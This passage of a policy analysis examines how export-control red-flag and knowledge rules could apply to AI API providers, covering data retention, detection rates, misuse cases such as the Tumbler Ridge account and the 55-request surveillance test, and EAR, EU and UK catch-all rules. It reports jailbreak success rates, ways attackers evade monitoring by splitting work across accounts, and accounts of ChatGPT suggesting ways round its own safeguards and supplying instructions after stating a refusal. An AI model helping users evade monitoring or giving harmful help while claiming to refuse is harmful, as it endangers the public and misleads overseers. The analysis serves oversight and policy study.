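*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that customers for advanced computing power declare their line of business, intended workloads and regions of deployment. The seller would check the declaration against business registers and, where available, annual reports and financial statements. An API provider could ask a shorter version of these questions at sign-up. The cost per customer would be small, but the provider would have to question every customer, as under the chip guidance.

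### When not looking is self-blinding

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives an example of self-blinding in which a firm has its sales staff tell potential customers not to discuss what they want the product for. BIS says a policy of avoiding "bad" information does not protect a firm from liability and usually counts against it when BIS decides on a penalty. The firm in the example is clearly trying to avoid such information. API providers also limit what they can see, but often because customers with confidential data have asked them to.

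One such limit is a promise not to retain data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the company does not keep eligible customers' prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. Anthropic has similar agreements, but since 9 June 2026 it has excluded its most capable models from them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days' retention for those models on every platform that offers them.

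Anthropic's reason for retaining conversations is that some attacks show up only across many requests. A user might send hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. An espionage campaign can also be hard to recognise until a classifier compares many requests. By default, no employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, for example when an automated system flags one, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

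A promise to delete everything is usually not self-blinding if its purpose is confidentiality and the provider still checks requests as they arrive. Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results even for customers with zero-retention agreements, so it still has the warning, although the evidence behind it may be gone. That changes if the provider already suspects the customer. A sales manager who offered zero retention to a suspicious account to stop the abuse team's questions would be doing much the same as the exporter in BIS's example.

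A competitor that deletes everything might still struggle to claim that it did not know what it was giving up, because Anthropic has publicly explained the danger. But being aware of a general risk does not amount to knowing something about a particular customer. Exporters have less freedom to delete records, because the EAR requires them to keep records for five years.

Encrypted processing is harder to classify. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related requests. OpenAI was testing it with early customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The content stays on the customer's infrastructure or under encryption keys the customer controls, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*. When the system detects something,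 OpenAI receives a short signal naming the type of activity and decides whether to act. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds that OpenAI's staff still cannot open the content. Customers investigate the alerts themselves and can choose to hand over material.

This is hard to call self-blinding, because OpenAI would receive a warning that it does not get under ordinary zero retention. But it would lack the evidence to resolve the red flags it received, and would depend on the customer to investigate them. A bank with one dishonest employee would have every reason to investigate properly, but a customer that is a front for a hacking group would be investigating itself. OpenAI could ask for the material and treat a refusal as another red flag, but honest customers chose the system so that they would not have to share it.

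The law can override a provider's promise not to retain customer data. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material even for zero-retention customers, because US law requires it to report such material. A red flag law could require a similar exception for other serious misuse.

A provider could also build a service that encrypts everything and sends no information back to it. Under BIS's wording, that provider has arguably not cut off any information, because it never received any. A competitor that had monitored its customers for years and then stopped would look much worse, even though both would now see equally little. This is a weakness in applying the self-blinding rule to software, where the seller designs how information reaches it.

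When a provider sells through a reseller, the information is split between two companies. The provider may see the prompts without knowing who wrote them, while the reseller knows the users but may have no classifiers. Under Anthropic's retention rule, the location of the data adds to the difficulty, because Anthropic leaves the retained data in Amazon's or Google's systems when customers reach the covered models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud.

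A provider that never receives users' names probably does not blind itself by failing to ask for them. BIS's advice to banks supports this, since it does not expect them to collect extra names just for screening. Asking a reseller to remove user identifiers that it normally sends would be different. One of the chip flags treats doubt about the final user as suspicious, particularly for items whose seller would typically know the user. A maker of chip-making machines often installs them and so knows the user. An API provider selling through a reseller often does not, so the same doubt is much less suspicious.

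BIS has dealt with a similar gap in chip sales by giving the buyer duties of its own. A rule on chip exports to China in the Federal Register (2026) requires the company that finally receives the chips to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. An API provider could write similar duties into its contracts, requiring resellers to attach a stable code to each user's requests and answer questions about any user whose requests raised a flag. The provider could then investigate one suspicious user without learning the names of the others.

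### One account, from flag to decision

Suppose a company called Northmoor Security opens an account and says that it tests the websites of small shops for weaknesses, at the shops' request. Three weeks later, a classifier flags sixty requests from the account in one weekend, all concerning the network of a regional electricity company.

An investigator at the provider reads the requests. The classifier's score alone would prove little, since security testers send such prompts every day. But the requests involve an electricity company, not a small shop. That mismatch is the same kind of red flag as the bakery's lasers, and it gives the provider a reason to inquire.

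The investigator blocks the account's security-related requests until the matter is clear. An exporter can leave the goods in the warehouse while it asks questions, but blocking an API customer's requests may interrupt work already under way. If Northmoor is honest, it could lose a client over a delay of several days.

The investigator starts with what she can check alone. The business register shows that Northmoor is five months old, has one director and has not yet filed accounts. The name on the payment card matches the director's. All of this is consistent with a legitimate new company, but it isn't reassuring, because an attacker can also register a company and pay with a card.

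She then writes to Northmoor to ask who ordered the work, which systems the client allowed it to test and on what dates, who at the client can confirm this, and why the work differs from what Northmoor described at sign-up. An honest tester should have the answers ready, because breaking into a network without the owner's permission is usually a crime.

The director replies the next day that the business has grown faster than expected. He encloses a signed statement that all of Northmoor's work is authorised, along with a letter of permission on the electricity company's letterhead.

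The signed statement is weak evidence because an attacker would sign it too. Suppose the investigator had put the chance of misuse at 50 per cent, and that 99 per cent of honest customers and 95 per cent of attackers would sign. The signature multiplies the odds of misuse by 95/99, so the chance falls only to 49 per cent. A refusal would have been stronger evidence. Only 1 per cent of honest customers but 5 per cent of attackers would refuse, so a refusal would have multiplied the odds by five and raised the chance of misuse to 83 per cent.

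A signature has some use because it commits the customer to a story that the provider can check. If the story is false, the signature may also help a later fraud case, provided someone can find the signer. The letter is more promising because it names a client, but anyone could forge one by copying a letterhead.

The investigator therefore calls the electricity company on the number listed on its own website and asks for the head of security. Suppose clients would confirm the work for 90 per cent of honest testers and for 1 per cent of attackers, who might have an accomplice inside. A confirmation would cut the chance of misuse from 49 per cent to about 1 per cent, and a failure to confirm would raise it to about 90 per cent. These percentages are invented, but the comparison would hold as long as attackers can easily sign forms and rarely get a real client's support.

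The head of security has never heard of Northmoor. The provider closes the account and keeps the records, and the call has already warned the target. If he had confirmed the work, the investigator would have restored full access and noted the reason. A later red flag would still require a new inquiry.

Real inquiries will often be inconclusive. The electricity company might refuse to discuss its security with a stranger on the telephone, leaving the flag unresolved. An exporter in that position has to give up the sale or go to BIS. The API provider could keep serving Northmoor for ordinary work, such as writing reports, while refusing anything to do with breaking into networks. That would limit the harm to an honest customer, but the provider would have to rely on its classifiers to tell the two kinds of work apart.

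Northmoor's case was also unusually easy to check because someone independent knew the answer. A university might be able to confirm a biologist's project in the same way, but nobody comparable can vouch for a customer who wants thousands of marketing emails that might be part of a scam. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats end-use checks as one layer of enforcement, not as the main defence against the most determined adversaries, and checks on API customers are likely to play the same role.

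### Red flags in two other laws

US law also uses the term "red flag" for identity theft and copyright, where it leads to different duties.

The Red Flags Rule, which the Federal Trade Commission and the banking regulators issued in 2007, requires banks and some other creditors to have a written programme for detecting and responding to signs of identity theft, such as an address that does not match a credit report. Unlike an exporter, a bank must have its programme ready before any red flag appears, and it can break the rule even if no thief ever opens an account and its staff know of no fraud.

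A rule of this kind would cover an API provider that ignores thousands of mostly false flags. A regulator could penalise the provider for having no reasonable way of responding to them, without showing that anyone knew about a particular misuser. But the identity-theft rule protects victims of identity theft, so it would not cover a customer who signs up under his own name and then misuses the model.

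The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives websites that host other people's material a safe harbour from damages for copyright infringement. A host can lose this protection if it has "red flag knowledge", meaning it is "aware of facts or circumstances from which infringing activity is apparent", and does not promptly remove the material. The Act does not require the host to monitor its site or search for infringements.

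*Viacom v. YouTube* (2012) shows how narrow this kind of knowledge is. Viacom, a media company, sued over thousands of clips on YouTube, citing YouTube employees' estimates that 75 to 80 per cent of the site's streams contained copyrighted material. The appeals court held that these estimates were not enough by themselves. YouTube had to be aware of facts that would make the infringement in specific clips obvious to a reasonable person. The court added that wilful blindness could sometimes prove such knowledge, but only of specific infringements.

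Under the copyright approach, a provider would have no duty to act if it knew that some of its flagged accounts belonged to misusers but not which ones. Under BIS's steps, it would have reason to start asking questions about any account whose flag raised reasonable suspicion.

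## What signs of misuse providers can see

A red flag duty is useful only if signs of misuse reach the provider. Sometimes they clearly do, as in June 2025, when OpenAI staff reviewed the account of a user who killed eight people in a Canadian town eight months later. But providers publish little about what they miss, and much of what they have disclosed concerns consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies that run these chatbots deal with users directly, which many API providers do not.

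### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety document it published with that model in August 2025, describes two layers of checks for dangerous biology. A fast classifier detects whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a slower model identifies what kind of biological information the answer contains and determines whether the user should see it. This order means OpenAI doesn't have to run the slower model on every conversation.

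These checks cover one conversation at a time. Account-level review combines a customer's conversations, because a badly worded question may explain triggering a monitor once but is an unlikely explanation for triggering it every day. People then read the worst cases. Gizmodo reports that when a ChatGPT user seems to be planning to hurt others, the system flags the conversation for a human reviewer, and OpenAI may tell the police if the reviewer finds an imminent threat. OpenAI and Anthropic also employ investigators who start from a suspicious account and look for others that belong to the same group.

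A provider that finds misuse can refuse an answer, ban the account, warn the victims or go to the authorities. Outsiders can rarely tell in advance which it will do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria. The median score was 18 per cent, and the commitments were often too vague to predict a company's decisions. The study assessed only the documents, so practice may be better. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026), who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, says the leading US companies have several layers of monitoring but describes their success as "mixed".

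### Measured detection and false alarms

The error rates that companies publish come mostly from tests, since nobody knows how many misusers are hidden in real traffic. For its o3 and o4-mini models, released in April 2025, OpenAI had testers spend about 1,000 hours trying to extract dangerous biological information. It then ran its monitor on the unsafe conversations they had produced, and the monitor would have blocked 98.7 per cent of them. OpenAI acknowledged that the test did not cover people who change their approach after being blocked. The test also did not measure how many harmless conversations the monitor would block, because it used only unsafe ones.

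Anthropic measured both kinds of error in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It attacked a model with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The classifiers cut the share of jailbreaks that worked from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They also raised the refusal rate on a sample of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A successor system that Anthropic described in January 2026 refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic.

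Even that low rate produces many flags on a busy API account. If a customer sends 1,000 harmless requests, each with an independent 0.05 per cent chance of being blocked, the chance of at least one block is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. A provider can therefore learn almost nothing from a single block. Only about 1.4 per cent of such customers would have three or more. In practice the blocks would not be independent, because a company that makes software for virologists will trigger a biology classifier repeatedly.

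Repeated attempts also help the provider catch attackers. If each new jailbreak had a 4.4 per cent chance of working, an attacker would need about 23 attempts on average to get one through. Together, the 22 or so blocked attempts before that would be a much stronger sign of misuse than any one of them. A provider that reviewed the account's activity as a whole could spot the pattern and close the account before the attacker succeeded.

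None of these tests measures what share of real misuse a provider catches. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that attacking a model can show how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but that researchers do not yet know how to translate that difficulty into an estimate of overall risk.

### What the published counts include

Providers also publish counts of what they report. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. The company made just over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter and gave no breakdown of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

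That is more than 300 child-safety reports for every referral when both are counted per quarter. The comparison is rough, partly because OpenAI may file several reports about one user. The two kinds of case also differ in what a reviewer has to establish. An abusive image is illegal in itself, and software can match it against known images. A conversation about violence may come from a novelist or a frightened teenager, so a reviewer has to judge what the person intends to do. Most of the misuse that a red flag duty would cover calls for a similar judgment about intent.

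### Two campaigns that providers stopped

In February 2025, OpenAI banned a group of accounts that it linked to China. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* recounts that the users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that searched social media for human rights demonstrations. They also had it write sales pitches that described passing the tool's findings to Chinese authorities, and analyse screenshots of announcements of Uyghur rights protests. The code alone might have belonged to a marketing firm, but the sales pitches gave OpenAI the customer's own description of a forbidden end use, which an exporter would rarely see.

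OpenAI was still finding similar users a year later. NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, as well as accounts belonging to romance scammers and people running influence operations.

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign whose operators had built what Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call a complex scaffold, meaning software that breaks a job into steps and feeds them to the model. Many of the steps resembled ordinary security testing, but the traffic as a whole was more unusual. At its peak, according to Anthropic's report of November 2025, it ran to thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified the affected organisations and worked with the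 authorities.

By then the attackers had already broken into a few of their targets. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* cites reports of a more damaging campaign, in which attackers used the same coding agent to take data on more than 100 million people from Mexican government systems. A duty to act on signs like these would more often have limited such attacks than prevented them.

Companies choose which cases to publish, and they publish cases they caught. The two campaigns therefore show that providers can see telling signs of misuse, but not how often they do.

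### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

The Tumbler Ridge case became public because of an attack rather than by OpenAI's choice. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and young half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that survivors, witnesses and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence.

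In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI vice-president O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system had detected the attacker's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". According to Mother Jones (2026), staff had debated calling the police before company leaders decided against it. After the attack, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning users had missed.

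The Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats with ChatGPT are known mainly from leaks. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) summarises a later Mother Jones article, which did not disclose its sources. According to that article, OpenAI closed her first account after she asked about mass killings at a real shopping mall, and ChatGPT later gave her tactical advice and suggested ways round its own safeguards.

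OpenAI argues in its defence that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Those numbers may help show that the chatbot usually behaved well. They also mean that OpenAI's systems held many warning signs about one person, though it is unclear how many came before the ban or how many anyone read.

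One lawsuit against OpenAI, quoted by Global News, alleges that about twelve employees saw an "imminent risk of serious harm to others" and recommended telling the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports further allegations that the company's public relations side overruled its investigators. OpenAI denies that its global affairs chief was involved or that public relations played any part. No court has tested either version.

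OpenAI certainly knew that a user was breaking its rules on violence. It is much less clear that it had "knowledge" in the export sense, which would require that somebody there thought she would very probably attack real people.

OpenAI's test of "credible and imminent" differs from the EAR's test of "high probability", so its decision that the case fell below its own threshold does not show whether the case met the EAR definition. That definition covers future events however distant, so it would include an attack that staff thought very likely but months away. But a threat with a 5 or 10 per cent probability can be credible enough to justify calling the police without being highly probable. OpenAI's 200 referrals in one quarter suggest that it now reports many people who would never have attacked anyone.

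The same ambiguity weakens the allegation about the twelve employees. Someone who recommends calling the police may think an attack is very likely, or may think that even a small chance of a massacre is too much. Internal messages could show which, and if an investigator thought an attack very likely, the company would probably have had knowledge too. On the public evidence, the signs gave the company a strong reason to inquire but did not establish that it was aware of a high probability of an attack.

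OpenAI inquired and then banned the customer. An exporter that still has doubts after inquiring can give up the sale, so the ban would probably have satisfied a duty copied from export law. That duty would not have required anyone to call the police. A legislature that wanted a warning in such cases would have to write a separate duty to report, as the United States has done for child sexual abuse material.

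The second account is a harder case for a red flag duty. OpenAI told Canadian ministers that it learned of the account only after the attacker's name became public. If so, it did not know that a banned user had returned. Only a negligence standard, or a rule requiring reasonable systems, would cover its failure to detect the account.

OpenAI has since changed its criteria and no longer requires a user to mention a target, a method and a time before it makes a referral. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it found the account today. Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Canada's AI minister went further and asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. The threshold mattered in this case because OpenAI had already received the signs of misuse.

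Courts have not decided whether American law already required a warning. On 7 December 2026, OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it does not have the duty a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. Sharma (2026) points out in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has ever applied a duty to warn to an AI company.

### Identity checks and vetted access

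Providers already ask some customers to prove who they are. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify their identity with a government-issued document before using certain advanced models through its API. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder to open many accounts. The check ties the account to a real person but doesn't show what that person wants the model for.

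Providers also try to establish the customer's purpose through programmes for sensitive work. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals verify their identity and companies apply on behalf of whole teams. Members get fewer refusals for defensive work, but OpenAI still forbids them to attack systems without permission. In April, Anthropic made its Claude Mythos Preview model available only to selected technology companies and other organisations, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software. For biology, the GPT-5 system card describes a programme that gives a less restricted model to vetted customers in fields such as biodefence.

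Vetting can make the remaining flags more informative. In the earlier invented example, a classifier flagged 95 misusers and about 10,000 innocent accounts, so a flagged account had a 0.9 per cent chance of misuse. Suppose four fifths of those innocent accounts belonged to professionals who then joined a vetted programme. The provider would have only about 2,000 innocent accounts left to question, and the chance of misuse would rise to 4.5 per cent. This assumes that misusers cannot pass the vetting or steal a vetted account.

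OpenAI also lets businesses that build on its API attach anonymous user codes to their requests, much like those suggested earlier for resellers. According to the GPT-5 system card, if OpenAI sees repeated requests for harmful biological information from a developer's product, it may cut off the developer for declining to use these codes. The codes' reliability depends on the business that assigns them, and a dishonest reseller could give the same user a new code every day.

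### What providers miss

A misuser who spreads work across several accounts weakens the evidence in each. Suppose 1 account in 100,000 is misused, and an attacker shows five independent signs, each five times as common among misusers as among other customers. If all five signs appear in one account, they multiply the odds of misuse by 5⁵, or 3,125. This raises the chance of misuse to about 3 per cent, which is enough to justify a closer look. If each sign appears in a different account, the chance for each account is only about 1 in 20,000, and nobody would investigate.

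Providers look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details or identical traffic patterns. Anthropic, for example, traced more than 24,000 accounts to three Chinese companies that it accused of copying its model's abilities. But those accounts had exchanged over 16 million messages with the model by the time Anthropic published its findings.

A customer can hide misuse by splitting a job into harmless-looking pieces, even within one account. A request to explain an error in a network program looks the same whether the program is for defence or attack, and the customer may assemble the pieces with software that the provider never sees. Goemans and colleagues argue that developers cannot foresee every system that others will build on their models, so tests before release will miss some of what those systems can do. They recommend more monitoring after release.

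Third-party clouds and zero-retention agreements further limit what providers can see. The information needed to link accounts may stay with the cloud company. If OpenAI had not kept the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations, its reviewers would have had little basis for choosing between banning her and ignoring the automated warning.

Refusals are also an unreliable sign, because models often fail to refuse. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* tested 55 plainly worded requests for help with surveillance, and ChatGPT gave substantive guidance on 33 of them. Some of its other answers stated a refusal and then supplied the instructions. The researchers chose the requests to explore what the chatbot might produce, so the result does not estimate how often it gives such help in everyday use. But a provider that counted only refusals would have missed most of these requests. The test could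 not show whether separate classifiers would have flagged them.

Providers can also mistake experts' legitimate work for misuse. Vaccine researchers ask about dangerous viruses, and honest security testers ask about attacks. Toner warns that many ways of restricting misuse would probably flag legitimate activity too. Programmes that vet users mainly help those with an employer or university to vouch for them, so independent researchers may still look like misusers.

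A customer who raises suspicion can also switch providers. In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI stated that the Tumbler Ridge attacker had complained about ChatGPT's newer, more cautious responses and written that she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent. If she did switch, her new provider would have had no record of the earlier flags or the ban unless OpenAI had shared them.

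## Catch-all rules on end use and end user

Signs of misuse matter legally only if they point to a use that a rule forbids. In US export law, many such rules are the catch-all controls in Part 744 of the EAR, which depend more on the use or user than on the item. Section 744.6 covers services as well as goods, and may already apply to an API provider that knowingly helps a weapons programme.

### The uses and users in Part 744

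Three sections deal with weapons of mass destruction. Section 744.2 covers nuclear explosives, 744.3 covers missiles and drones, and 744.4 covers chemical and biological weapons. Under BIS's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, an exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR if it knows that someone will use the item to design, make, store or repair such a weapon, anywhere in the world. BIS refuses the licence if the export would make a "material contribution" to the weapon. The exporter must apply even if it thinks its contribution would be trivial.

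Some of these rules once covered the "use" of a weapon, which the EAR defined as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing. Read literally, the "use" provision applied to an exporter only if its goods would serve all six activities. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) replaced the word "use" with a list of activities, any one of which is enough.

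The rule for ordinary military customers, BIS's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, covers every item bound for the military in Russia or Belarus, but only certain listed items for those in China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Venezuela. A "military end user" can be an army, a national police force or a private company whose work is meant to support military end uses. BIS publishes a list of these users but warns that it is incomplete, so exporters must judge unlisted buyers themselves.

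The rules are stricter for military intelligence. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers* applies to every item and lists agencies such as Russia's GRU and North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau. BIS presumes that it will refuse a licence.

Section 744.23 covers supercomputers and the manufacture of advanced chips. In November 2023, BIS also used it to require a licence for selling advanced chips to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the buyer was located. BIS later moved that requirement to section 742.6 (Holland & Knight, 2026). The requirement depends on who owns the buyer, which a seller can often look up, rather than on what the buyer intends. The November 2026 rule on remote access added another end-use control for chips.

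### Knowledge and is-informed letters

A catch-all rule can be triggered by an exporter's own knowledge or by BIS informing the exporter that it needs a licence. Under section 744.4, BIS may give this notice when it sees an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach a chemical or biological weapons programme. That risk could be well below a high probability, and BIS does not have to show that the exporter knew about it.

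Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give a company such a notice under section 744.4. If the notice is oral, a written version must follow within two working days. An exporter that receives no notice must still act on what it knows.

According to BIS's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024), each is-informed letter specifies which items or activities it covers, how to apply for a licence and how BIS will judge applications. Ignoring the letter carries the same penalties as breaking any other licence requirement. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) adds that the government keeps the letters private, has used them fairly regularly for chip exports to China, and often follows them with public restrictions.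 The June 2026 restrictions on two Anthropic models, since withdrawn, also took this form, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

BIS has gentler ways to warn a company. In a "supplier list" letter, it names foreign firms that have, for example, appeared in commercial trade data as sending sensitive goods to Russia, and asks the company to check its dealings with them for red flags. In a "red flag" letter, it warns that one of the company's own customers may already have passed on the same type of item illegally. BIS says this history creates a "high probability" of a violation. Before shipping anything more, the company must find positive evidence that the customer has stopped.

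Letters like these could help an API provider with the problem of rare misuse. A classifier might give a flagged account a 1 per cent chance of misuse, while an intelligence agency might know that the company behind the account buys for a missile programme. A letter naming that company would give the provider specific information it could hardly ignore. But letters can only name customers the government already knows about, and someone misusing the API can open a new account under another name much faster than an official can write a letter.

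### Section 744.6 and the conduct of US persons

The rules described so far concern exports of items, so their effect on an API provider depends on whether giving access to a model is an export. Section 744.6 also covers contracts, services and employment. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the Commerce Department must require licences for certain activities of US persons, whether or not those activities involve an export subject to the EAR. "US persons" include American citizens and permanent residents, anyone in the United States, and companies organised under US law, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

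The text in force in August 2026, in the eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, forbids US persons to "support" any of the following without a licence:

- nuclear explosive devices, except in or by certain exempted countries
- missiles in or by countries in two groups, which include China and Iran
- chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world
- whole plants for making certain chemical weapons precursors, outside a group of countries that coordinate their chemical controls
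- military-intelligence end uses and end users in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and certain embargoed countries.

The kind of support most relevant to an API provider is "performing any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" a listed use or user. Before 2021, the section covered only activities that a person knew would "directly assist" a weapons programme. BIS widened it because the 2018 Act allowed controls on activities that "may support" such a programme.

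The word "may" makes the rule considerably broader. Suppose an investigator at an API provider is 90 per cent sure that a customer works for an Iranian missile programme, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the programme will use the model's answers about metal fatigue. The chance that the answers end up in a missile is then 27 per cent (0.9 × 0.3), which is not a high probability. The provider would therefore probably lack the knowledge required by a rule about items the exporter knows *will be used* in a missile. Section 744.6 requires only knowledge that the service *may* assist the programme, which the provider probably has.

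The more sensible reading of "may" requires the US person to know about a particular programme or user, and allows uncertainty only about whether the service will help it. BIS's wording doesn't spell out this limit, but without it the section would cover almost everyone. Every American publisher of chemistry textbooks, for example, knows that some reader may be making a weapon.

### Whether the section already covers API providers

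Suppose an investigator at an American API provider concludes that a customer is almost certainly developing a biological weapon, and the provider keeps the account open. The provider is a US person performing a service under a contract, it very probably has knowledge through its investigator, and biological weapons are among the end uses listed in section 744.6. On the wording alone, the provider is already violating that section.

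The provider would find it hard to argue that the section covers only dealing in goods. Its examples of forbidden services include buying, storing, transporting and freight forwarding, and a court might limit "service" to similar work. But the examples also include financing, and the text says they are not exhaustive. In 2021, BIS also described contracts, services and employment as "activities unrelated to exports". A court could still hesitate to apply the section to a service that hardly existed when BIS wrote it.

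The provider might also say that its model only repeated published information. Section 744.6 expressly excludes published information from its rules on chip-making, but those exclusions do not limit the general prohibitions on weapons and military intelligence. A provider therefore cannot count on that defence, although it would have a constitutional free-speech argument.

The content of the service hardly matters when the customer is a military-intelligence user. If a provider knows that a customer is a Chinese military-intelligence unit, even help with its payroll may "benefit" the unit. The definition covers only the intelligence organisations of armed forces, so this part of the section could apply to some state hacking groups but not to China's Ministry of State Security, which is a civilian agency. Anthropic's public account of the 2025 espionage campaign does not establish whether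 the attackers met the definition.

In July 2024, BIS proposed to widen the section to cover support for certain military users, military production and intelligence users beyond the armed forces (*End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls*, 2024). The August 2026 text contains none of these additions.

Section 744.6 also does not apply where another federal agency requires a licence for the activity or forbids it. Russia's GRU, for example, is under Treasury sanctions, so sanctions law may govern a service to it instead. The section does not cover fraud, ordinary cybercrime or surveillance by civilian police.

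Even within its scope, the section imposes no general duty to investigate customers. It depends on what the provider "knows", so a provider that ignores thousands of weak flags may escape it, as it may the other end-use rules. BIS could partly close this gap by sending a provider an is-informed letter that names particular customers. Section 744.6 lets BIS require a licence this way when an activity merely "could involve" support for a listed use or user.

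BIS can also inform everyone at once by changing the regulations, as it has done for Americans who ship or service chip-making equipment for advanced factories in China. Under that provision, "appropriate due diligence" includes reviewing public information, market data, end-use statements and what the item can do. BIS has written no equivalent for people who sell access to models.

### The May 2025 statement on training

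BIS came closest to applying section 744.6 to AI services on 13 May 2025, with its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. The statement concerns the training of AI models for parties headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, or in Macau. It says three activities may require a licence: exporting advanced chips to a cloud company that will do the training, transferring chips already abroad for that purpose, and providing support or services that may assist the training.

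In each case, BIS requires "knowledge" that the resulting model will serve a weapons of mass destruction or military-intelligence purpose. The statement therefore doesn't cover an American engineer who helps a Chinese company train a shopping assistant, unless she knows of such a purpose. But BIS also threatens to put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that "could support" these purposes, even if they have broken no rule.

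The statement mostly concerns chips, but its wording on services is broader and could cover an API provider whose answers a Chinese developer uses to train its own model. BIS defines training as feeding large quantities of data into a model while optimising its performance, and another model's answers can be part of that data. When Anthropic traced 24,000 accounts to three Chinese companies, it had reason to think its service was assisting their training. For the controls to apply, it would also have needed to know that their models were meant for weapons or military intelligence, and heavy copying alone doesn't show that.

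Lawyers mostly agreed about the direction of BIS's policy. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability-Based Enforcement* advises companies to read "for or on behalf of" a Chinese party as "directly or indirectly". According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, the statement and the guidance published with it set new standards for knowledge and due diligence, even though they are not regulations. They make it harder for a company to claim later that it never considered where a model might end up, but they don't lower the legal threshold.

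The statement covers only training, so it does not cover a military-intelligence unit's use of a finished model through an API to write reports. Section 744.6 could still apply to the provider directly.

### The EU and UK tests

Under Article 4 of Regulation (EU) 2021/821, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if its national authority has informed it that the item is or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for certain military uses in an arms-embargoed country, or as a part for illegally exported military goods. If the exporter is itself "aware" that the item is intended for such a use, it must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also require a licence when the exporter has grounds for suspecting such a use.

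Article 5 applies a similar system to unlisted cyber-surveillance items meant for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. As WorldECR (2021) quotes it, the duty to notify arises when an exporter is aware of the intended use "according to its due diligence findings". The wording doesn't cover exporters that failed to check their customers, so such a company could argue that it had no findings and therefore no duty to notify. The article would rarely apply to a general-purpose model anyway, because the regulation defines cyber-surveillance items as products specially designed for covert surveillance. A surveillance tool built on the model might qualify.

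Britain's rule for weapons of mass destruction requires much less certainty. Article 6 of the Export Control Order 2008, reproduced in *Export and Transfer Controls*, applies to anyone with "grounds for suspecting" that an unlisted item is or may be intended for such weapons. That person may not export the item unless, "having made all reasonable enquiries", they are satisfied that it will not be used for such weapons. Under the US guidance, ignoring a red flag is mainly evidence that an exporter had knowledge, but in Britain an exporter that has grounds for suspicion and ships without asking has broken the law, even if the buyer turns out to be honest.

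The table shows how each of these tests would apply to the same case, in which a company plans to sell an ordinary, unlisted valve to a foreign dealer that may be buying for a chemical weapons plant.

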